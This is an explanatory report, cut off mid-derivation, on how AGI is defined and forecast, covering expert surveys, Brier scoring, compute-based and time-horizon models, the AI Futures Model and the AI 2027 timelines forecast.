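# Can models reliably forecast artificial general intelligence and its effects on humanity?

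## What exactly is being forecast, and what would count as a reliable forecast?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. In the 1990s, a low point for the field, a small group of researchers who still hoped to build thinking machines used the term for their goal. Now the largest AI companies aim to build AGI, governments have begun to plan for it, and many people try to forecast when it will arrive, how it would change economies and societies, and whether humanity would survive it. Some of them poll experts. Others build quantitative models, which turn assumptions about computing power, research effort or the pace of recent progress into a date or a range of dates. The forecast dates run from the late 2020s to the next century.

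By late 2026, people disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, adds that some older definitions were met several years ago, while others require essential faculties that today's systems still lack. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, for example, dates AGI to the first large language models, because they could do tasks they had not been directly trained to do.

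An argument like that can go on forever, but somebody has to be able to check a forecast later against what happened. So the people who run serious forecasting exercises write down their definitions, and the details matter a great deal.

### Three definitions and their dates

Two of the most quoted definitions, those of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and "full automation of labour", come from a survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues polled 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, asking some questions about HLMI and others about full automation of labour. A third definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025. According to its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel includes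 computer scientists, economists and technologists, who answer new questions every month. The institute also puts the questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range geopolitical questions. LEAP asked its AGI question in April and May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the wording and the answers.

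| | HLMI | Full automation of labour | LEAP's AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every task | Every occupation | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than human workers | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 |
| Cost | Below that of human workers | Below that of human workers | At most five times that of equivalent human labour |
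| Availability | Feasible | Feasible | On sale |
| Who decides | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | The panel, by majority |
| Date with a 50% chance | 2047 | 2116 | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it comes before 2100 |

The 69-year gap in this table between the dates for all tasks (2047) and all occupations (2116) is odd. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too, or be very close. Both questions included the same instruction to think about "feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore cases such as jury service, where being human matters in itself. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than sixty years.

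Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and offer possible explanations, but don't claim to know the cause. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about full automation came after several others about particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher), and thinking through real jobs may make people more cautious. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Or they may have imagined a world where employers had actually replaced everyone, despite instructions to the contrary.

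*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, makes that last mistake. It describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey's wording rules out that requirement. If specialists writing a review can misread the question, some of the 774 researchers who answered it in the middle of a long survey probably did too.

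Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked, even when the definition stays the same. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within a fixed number of years. A perfectly consistent person's answers would fit the same probability curve either way. For HLMI, the first method put a 50% chance of arrival 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows an equally clear effect in the raw answers. Respondents asked when HLMI would be 50% likely gave a median of 20 years, while those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%.

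Nobody knows which method yields better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weighted the two equally. They fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers and averaged the curves. The average crosses 50% in 2047. Adamczewski used the same data but pooled tasks with occupations and took the median of the curves instead of the mean, and got 2073, which is 26 years later. Adamczewski has little confidence that the median is better than the mean here, and advises against quoting any single year. The alternative is a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Even this range doesn't show how much the experts disagree. The middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048.

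LEAP's question is much more precise, but its headline median of 2050 is conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and superforecasters also gave 80%. If that happens, the expert median for when is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these probabilities gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and even odds only in the later 2050s, though this is approximate because medians across a group don't combine exactly.

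It is also, strictly speaking, a forecast of a vote. A panellist who expected AGI in 2040 but thought the other panellists would take five years to acknowledge it should answer 2045. The answers are therefore a slightly imprecise measure of what people believe about AI, but the vote will eventually give a result that the institute can score everyone against.

In most rows of the table, HLMI seems the harder target. It covers every task, including physical work, and requires machines to be cheaper than people, whereas LEAP allows them to cost five times as much. LEAP's standard is clearly higher on availability, and perhaps on the quality of the humans the machines are compared with. Overall, these differences would suggest a later date for HLMI. The forecast dates are nearly the same, though they come from different people more than two years apart, and most forecasts moved earlier in between.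 Respondents probably didn't base their dates closely on the exact definitions.

Labels don't reliably identify what is being forecast either. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also uses the term HLMI, but for AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, and the median forecast among its survey respondents was 2030. On Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to contribute, the median in a 2026 listing was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030, about three years later, for the first "general" one. The much larger gap between 2030 and 2050 partly reflects who was asked as well as the wording, since people who volunteer for AI forecasting exercises may well expect faster progress than a panel chosen by someone else.

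### Capability, deployment, transformation

All three definitions concern what AI can do, but many people who ask about AGI want to know what will happen to their job or their country, which is a different question with a different date. Sarma and colleagues separate three targets. *Capability* is reached when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* comes when people build that ability into widely used products and ways of working. *Transformation* begins when the effects become measurable at scale, in productivity, labour markets or national security.

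The lag between adopting a technology and seeing its economic effects can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories took up electricity. Software spreads faster than wiring, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, so electricity's timetable shouldn't be applied directly to AI. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour before 2045 could both be right. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found respondents who expected both large gains in capability by 2030 and annual GDP growth of only about 2.5%.

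Forecasters are explicitly told to treat HLMI and full automation of labour as capability targets. LEAP's AGI is partly a deployment target, because the system must be on sale. "Transformative AI", a term common in the modelling literature, is furthest from a pure capability target because it is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016 to mean AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasts of transformative AI and HLMI that are ten years apart therefore don't necessarily conflict.

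### What makes a forecast a model

A predictive model is a rule that turns stated inputs into a forecast. Suppose that some measure of AI ability must grow a thousandfold before AGI, and that it doubles every year. Ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand, so the forecast is AGI in ten years. If the doubling time is eighteen months, the forecast is fifteen years. A modeller who isn't sure of the doubling time can assign probabilities to a range of values and get a probability for each date. Real timeline models are more complicated, but this example shows their appeal. Anyone who disagrees with the forecast can find the input responsible, change it, and see how the forecast changes.

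A survey records what people believe, and their reasons may be good, bad or missing. Prediction markets and forecasting platforms also collect beliefs, but they give people a reason to be careful, either money or a public score, and let them revise their estimates the day news breaks. They need an event that someone can check, and the simplest way to get one is to define the target narrowly. Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes their AGI forecasts earlier, since a narrow definition is easier to meet. A scenario is a detailed story about how events could unfold. A scenario of AGI in 2028 can help people prepare without first agreeing on how likely it is, as military planners do for contingencies, but it can't be scored for accuracy if it comes without a probability.

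In practice these methods overlap. Modellers often have to guess their most important inputs, so their models include a good deal of expert opinion, and survey respondents and traders read the models. Sarma and colleagues argue that the general shift towards earlier dates deserves more weight because it appears across independent methods. That's fair up to a point, but the methods aren't fully independent. Much of the shift could come from one set of people whose reactions to the same run of impressive AI releases are recorded in three kinds of data.

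### What reliable means

Weather forecasters have thought about what makes a forecast reliable for longer than anyone in AI, and their standard carries over well. The first requirement is *calibration*, which means that of all the events to which a forecaster gives 70%, about 70% should happen. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a dry day. So the second requirement is that forecasts be informative. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) gives the usual formula, that forecasts should be "as sharp as possible subject to calibration". A sharp forecast gives probabilities near 0% or 100%, or a narrow range of dates.

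Checking either quality requires *resolution*, the settling of a question by a known outcome. Metaculus once asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release. OpenAI did not, so the question resolved "no" and every forecaster got a score. Whether GPT-5 *was* AGI would have been a more interesting question, but practically impossible to settle.

The most common score is the Brier score. Write $p$ for the probability that the forecaster gave, and $y$ for the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared gap over all $N$ questions:

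$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(p_n - y_n)^2$$

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Forecasting 50% every time gives a score of 0.25. Siegert (2013) explains in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* that forecasters can only worsen their expected score by exaggerating or hedging instead of stating their real belief. Someone who believes 70% and states $q$ can expect a score of $0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2$, which equals $0.21 + (q-0.7)^2$ and is smallest when $q$ is 0.7.

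Suppose two forecasters estimate the chances of the same five events, three of which happen. The vague forecaster gives every event a 60% chance, while the bold one gives each event either 90% or 10%.

| Question | Outcome | Vague | Squared error | Bold | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Happened | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| B | Happened | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| C | Happened | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
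| D | Did not | 60% | 0.36 | 10% | 0.01 |
| E | Did not | 60% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.81 |
| **Average** | | | **0.24** | | **0.17** |

The bold forecaster scores better despite a bad miss on question E, even though the vague forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the events did happen. The score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones, plus a term for how unpredictable the events were. (Statisticians call the penalty "reliability" and the credit "resolution", but both words have other meanings in this report, so "discrimination" is a clearer name for the credit.) The unpredictability term is 0.24 for both forecasters. The vague forecaster's penalty and credit are both 0, which leaves a score of 0.24. The bold forecaster has a penalty of 0.02, because only three of the four events at 90% happened, and a credit of 0.09, so the score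 is 0.02 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.17.

Bold forecasts are still risky. If the bold forecaster had also got C wrong, by saying 10% instead of 90%, the average would have been 0.33, far worse than the vague forecaster's. Siegert constructed an example in which an imaginary forecaster faces six equally common kinds of event and gives exactly the right probability for five of them. For the sixth, which has a true probability of 55%, the forecaster claims certainty. Overconfidence about that one kind of event makes the whole record slightly worse than forecasting the overall average of 30% every time.

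Five questions are far too few to tell skill from luck, and even 250 fall surprisingly short. Siegert simulated a set of 250 forecasts a hundred times, always with the same imaginary forecaster, whose true miscalibration penalty was 0.034. The estimates of that penalty had a standard deviation of about 0.012, more than a third of its true value.

AGI has no settled cases yet, so no forecaster has a track record on the question, and no one can compute a Brier score for a timeline model's date. Splitting the forecast into many questions (AGI by 2030, by 2035, by 2040) would help less than the number of questions suggests, because the same course of events settles them all, and a forecaster who is lucky on one is likely to be lucky on the rest. Even AGI's arrival would be weak evidence of how good the forecasts were. If someone gave it a 10% chance by 2030 and it arrived in 2029, they might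 have been badly wrong, or the estimate might have been sound and an unlikely event happened. Evidence that an AGI forecaster is calibrated has to come from other questions that resolve sooner and more often.

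## How do models arrive at a date for AGI?

Most timeline models are more elaborate versions of the doubling example above. They differ mainly in the quantity they extrapolate. Around 2020 the most influential of them used computing power. Since 2025 many have used the length of the tasks that AI can finish. In August 2026 one group added two measures, how much AI speeds up programmers and how much money AI companies make.

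### Computing power

People have long measured machines against the brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a brain performs per second and predicted AGI by 2010. By 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. But a computer as fast as a brain also needs the right program, and nobody knew how to write one. Developers now mostly avoid that problem by training a neural network on examples until it performs well, and networks trained with more computing power ("compute") usually perform better. So the useful question became how much compute it would take to *train* a system as capable as a person.

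The best-known model is from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report about transformative AI. The research group Epoch AI explains that Cotra treats compute as the key bottleneck to progress, which replaces a vague question about intelligence with one about a measurable quantity. The report starts from an estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of about $10^{15}$ basic calculations per second, though the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower.

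Cotra then took several guesses from biology about how much training an AI would need. Perhaps it needs as much compute as a person uses in growing up. A brain that runs for 30 years, or about $10^9$ seconds, performs about $10^{24}$ calculations. Or perhaps developers would have to repeat the work of evolution, which would take more than a quadrillion times as much. Most of the weight went to hypotheses in between, in which developers train a network about as large as the brain:

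$$\text{training compute} = F \times H \times N$$

$F$ is the compute the network uses per second of experience, $H$ is how many seconds of experience pass before it gets a signal about how well it did, and $N$ is the number of such trials. Experiments on existing networks give a rough rule for $N$, which rises with the size of the network. $H$ is mostly guesswork. A network that predicts the next word in a text gets its signal at once, but one that learns to run research projects might not get a signal for a year, or about 30 million seconds. The choice of $H$ alone can therefore multiply the estimate of total compute by tens of millions. Cotra assigned a combined 90% probability to the biological hypotheses and 10% to the possibility that they were all too low.

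Cotra projected three trends to turn an amount of compute into a year: better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, chips get cheaper, and developers spend more. The forecast date is the first year when someone would pay for a training run large enough to meet the requirement, which isn't necessarily the year when somebody succeeds. The median was 2052, in a range from 2036 to 2100. In 2022 Cotra moved to a personal median of about 2040, partly because AI that could speed up AI research seemed easier to build and might be enough to bring about the remaining advances.

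The most damaging error in Cotra's forecast was in its trend projections, which had seemed safer than the untestable biological assumptions that critics mostly attacked. The Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom but says a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. Cotra's projections implied that *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms, would grow about 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew about 10.7-fold a year. If AGI needs a million times more effective compute than today's systems, reaching that level would take almost eleven years at the slower rate and less than six at the faster one.

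The trends in Cotra's model also don't depend on what AI can do, which stops making sense once AI does some of the research that drives them. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model adds this feedback from AI to research by combining Cotra's framework with economists' models of automation. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model's main purpose is to estimate how long the economy would take to go from partial to total automation.

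In Davidson's model, the effective compute of the largest training run determines what share of tasks AI can do, including tasks in chip design and AI research. AI and human researchers together improve chips and algorithms, although each improvement is harder to find than the last. These improvements raise effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks, and the cycle repeats. The user has to supply the effective compute at which AI could do every task, and how much less it would need to do 20% of them. Nobody knows either number. If the gap is small, AI in the model goes very quickly from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them.

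With the inputs Davidson chose, the model gives a date of about 2040 for AGI. More recent figures for compute and algorithms bring that forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets website visitors try their own inputs and includes a *Monte Carlo* analysis. A computer draws 10,000 sets of inputs at random from ranges the modellers consider plausible, runs the model on each set, and counts how often each result occurs. The output can be no more reliable than those ranges, even though it looks like a statistical finding.

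Compute-based models take chip prices, training budgets and the past pace of algorithmic improvement from data. Sarma and colleagues argue that compute trends have real predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware. But to estimate how much compute AGI would take, Cotra had to assume that the brain is a good guide. Davidson also had to assume how automation spreads from one task to the next as compute grows.

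### The length of tasks

By 2025, AI could do enough useful work for forecasters to extrapolate its abilities directly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed doing this with the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes at a given success rate. The paper came from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems.

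METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average (the geometric mean) of the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it falls back on estimates. An AI system then attempts each task six times. AI tends to fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

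$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $k$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon. If $k$ is 1, an AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours, since $1/(1 + 3/12) = 0.8$.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours, which the AI usually finishes several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the AI may do much better or worse on any particular one. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

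METR originally estimated that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, or grown a little over threefold a year. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months since 2023. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a more recent report in The Information that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

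Turning a horizon into a date takes one line of arithmetic:

$$\text{months to go} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{target horizon}}{\text{current horizon}}\right)$$

Suppose the best AI had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026. That horizon would have to double 5.75 times to reach a working month of about 167 hours, and 9.33 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Target (80% success) | Doublings needed | If horizons double every 4 months | If they double every 7 months |
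|---|---|---|---|
| One-month task (167 hours) | 5.75 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| One-year task (2,000 hours) | 9.33 | June 2029 | October 2031 |

The four dates span three and a half years, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would bring the earliest one forward by only about two months. Exponential trends appeal to forecasters largely because even a large error about the present shifts the forecast date by only a few doubling times.

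Some measurement errors have a limited effect on the forecast date. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual variation between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. In the example above, that would shift the dates by five months at the faster pace and eight at the slower one. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

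Errors that grow with the length of the task would be more serious, because they would change the slope. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. Their quick times would make the longest tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, so progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem in results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. METR's curve treats every doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty, but tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's assumption holds up fairly well outside the 2-to-30-minute range,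 but nobody can yet check it for tasks that take a year.

Time Horizon 1.1 also has few tasks that the newest systems fail, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. Estimates for recent models also depend more on the choice of statistical method. METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its fitting procedure in March 2026 lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

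In November METR moved to a harder test. Its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities are also becoming more difficult to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that would take people far longer and some that call for judgement. In one of the judgement tasks, AI systems had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

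Time horizons also depend on the type of task. METR's standard tasks come with clear instructions, and a computer can check the results. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are especially easy and cheap to check, but two or three times shorter on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies. A factor of 20 is more than four doublings, so the choice of tasks can change the horizon as much as a year and a half of progress. The recent speed-up may be uneven too. Epoch AI found acceleration in three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily use reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers.

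METR compares AI with people who are new to a project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. An AI that completes a one-month task has done what would take a newcomer a month, but someone who knows the project may need much less time. This makes a time horizon on software tasks an awkward stand-in for AGI, which by the definitions in the previous section would have to cover almost every kind of cognitive work.

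Extrapolating a trend also assumes that whatever drives it will continue. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) ties the growth rate of time horizons to that of compute. If compute grew at half its present rate, a four-month doubling time would become eight months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because companies can't keep rapidly increasing the share of their compute that goes to reinforcement learning once that share is already large. The newest doubling time doesn't yet show this slowdown.

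Trend extrapolation takes the current horizon and its past growth from data, which are quite good for tasks of up to about a day. The forecaster must assume that growth will continue at a similar rate far beyond the tasks tested so far, and decide how long a software task an AI must be able to complete to count as AGI.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, released the AI Futures Model in December 2025 to replace an earlier timelines model. The new model combines the trend in horizons with a feedback loop like Davidson's. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, would make the company's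 human researchers unnecessary too. The milestone closest to AGI is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The model simulates a leading AI company that divides its compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. Effective compute, $E$, stands for the ability of its AI. It is the product of training compute $C$ and software efficiency $S$:

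$$E = C \times S$$

Compute follows a projection, while software efficiency depends on research:

$$\text{growth rate of } S = \frac{T \times X}{S^{\beta}}$$

$X$ is how quickly the company can run experiments, and $T$ is "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. The $S^{\beta}$ in the denominator represents progress getting harder as the easy ideas run out. If $\beta$ is 1, for example, doubling the efficiency of the software also doubles the research effort needed to maintain the same rate of growth.

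AI first enters the loop through coding. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more coding tasks, so the company can write the software for its experiments faster. By default, though, the modellers count a tenfold increase in coding labour as only about a threefold increase, because people and programs working in parallel get in each other's way. The experiments also need compute, so even unlimited free coders would increase $X$ only up to a ceiling.

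Taste does not depend on experiment compute in this way. The modellers assume that the best human researchers have about four times the taste of a median one, and that AI moves up this scale and beyond it as effective compute rises. Suppose each doubling of effective compute brings $m$ doublings of taste. With compute and experiments held constant, $T$ is proportional to $S^m$, so the growth rate of $S$ is proportional to $S^{m-\beta}$. If $m$ is larger than $\beta$, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and AI research accelerates without new chips. If $m$ is smaller, the feedback still helps but gradually fades. With Eli Lifland's inputs of December 2025, $m$ was larger than $\beta$ in 38% of the simulations.

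To turn this path for effective compute into a date for the Automated Coder, the modellers also need a threshold, the effective compute at which it arrives. At first they related METR's time horizons to effective compute, guessed what horizon an Automated Coder would need, and read off the corresponding compute. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo cut his guess for the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

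By August the group saw "huge weaknesses" in relying on horizons alone. It is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether growth in horizons is superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead therefore added two other ways to set the threshold. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also raises the problem of superexponential growth, objecting that the setting for it could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival by two decades. The paper's alternative model has 8 adjustable inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

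The modellers' preferred measure is *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a threshold of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. In the full model, the modellers instead enter today's uplift and its growth rate, and calculate the threshold from how automation spreads through coding tasks.

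A twentyfold speed-up is a much clearer target than a one-year time horizon because engineers can recognise it more easily, but the starting point is still unclear. A METR study measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4. With the other two estimates unchanged, starting from 1.2 moves the Automated Coder to May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027.

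The other addition is revenue, which for the leading AI company has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The modellers extend that relationship and guess how much the company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is much harder to dispute than a survey of engineers, but it also depends on prices and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers rather than to do research.

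The authors were surprised that all three methods gave similar dates, and took the agreement as a somewhat encouraging sign. But the same few people chose the inputs for every method, so the results are not three independent confirmations. The authors admit they may have unconsciously picked values that fit their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before settling on inputs for the full one.

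Each author weighted the methods, with the most weight on uplift, and then adjusted the result for whatever the model might leave out. Their August forecasts for the Automated Coder assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
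| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three people who built and used the same model reached median dates for AGI more than two years apart, and the dates by which they gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving differ by forty years.

These forecasts were out of date in less than three months. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then.

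In response, the group used a Monte Carlo model in another way, keeping only the simulations that matched the new estimate and looking at what happened next in them. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. It moved later when they also required the simulations to match a smaller, 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because that implied slower growth than in most of the simulations they had kept. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

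The new evidence is important, but it doesn't support precise estimates. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic's overall speed-up, and the filtered forecast comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model. The forecast was published quickly, with a warning that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would overturn the main conclusions.

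The AI Futures Model bases more of its inputs on data than its predecessors did, including time horizons, compute, revenue, and now some evidence of how much AI is speeding up research. Its authors still have to use their own judgment to estimate the research taste of future AI, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and the point at which a company could do without its engineers. The forecast for AGI is weaker still, because it depends on a conversion from skill at AI research to general ability that they describe as very rough.

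## How much do the dates depend on the modeller's assumptions?

*Parameter uncertainty* is doubt about the numbers put into a model. For example, a forecaster may think that time horizons double every four months but admit that the true figure could be three or seven. *Structural uncertainty* is doubt about whether the model has the right form. The same forecaster may wonder whether horizons will keep doubling at a steady pace, or whether a long horizon on software tasks would amount to AGI.

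Monte Carlo analysis, which runs a model thousands of times with random inputs, accounts only for doubt about the inputs, because every run uses the same equations. If those equations leave out AI researchers' need for computing power to run experiments, the resulting range of dates won't show the omission. Some modellers have the computer choose at random between several equations. But they still have to think of the alternatives and decide how likely each one is, so any equation they didn't think of gets a probability of zero.

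The best-documented example is the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. The team published its code, a physicist critiqued the model in detail, and members of the team have since revised their forecasts several times and explained why.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over coding at a leading company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent later that year. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks. One of its research supplements, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. It defined this as an AI that would let a company use 5% of its compute to run thirty copies for each of its human research engineers, with each copy working thirty times as fast as the best of those engineers.

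The simpler of their two methods extended METR's time horizons. They started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, METR's measurement for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their central estimate of the doubling time was 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's figures of 7 months since 2019 and 3.5 months since the start of 2024. Each forecaster then chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half of work. Lifland's was ten years, mainly because METR's tidy tasks leave out much of what makes real projects hard. They added about four months for the coder to become fast and cheap enough, subtracted about one because companies have better AI internally than they sell, and assumed that AI would speed up research along the way.

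They also had to decide whether the doubling time would change. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would stay constant, a 45% chance that growth would be superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. So the model included some structural uncertainty, in the form of three possible curves, but the starting horizon and the 10% change in doubling time were the same in every run.

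This method gave both of them a median of 2027, with an 80% range of 2025 to 2039 for Lifland and 2025 to 2033 for Jurkovic. They put more trust in a second method, which estimated when AI would master a set of research engineering tasks called RE-Bench, then added time for the abilities it would still lack, such as handling large codebases or working without constant feedback. With this method, Lifland's median was 2028 and Jurkovic's was 2027, while a group of professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch got 2032. Different guesses about the inputs produced this five-year gap even though the model's form was the same.

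### A curve that outweighs the data

The authors described the superexponential curve only in words. In June 2025 the computational physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, wrote it out as an equation. If the first doubling takes $d$ months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the time needed for $n$ doublings is

$$d + 0.9d + 0.9^2d + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}d = d \times \frac{1 - 0.9^n}{0.1}$$

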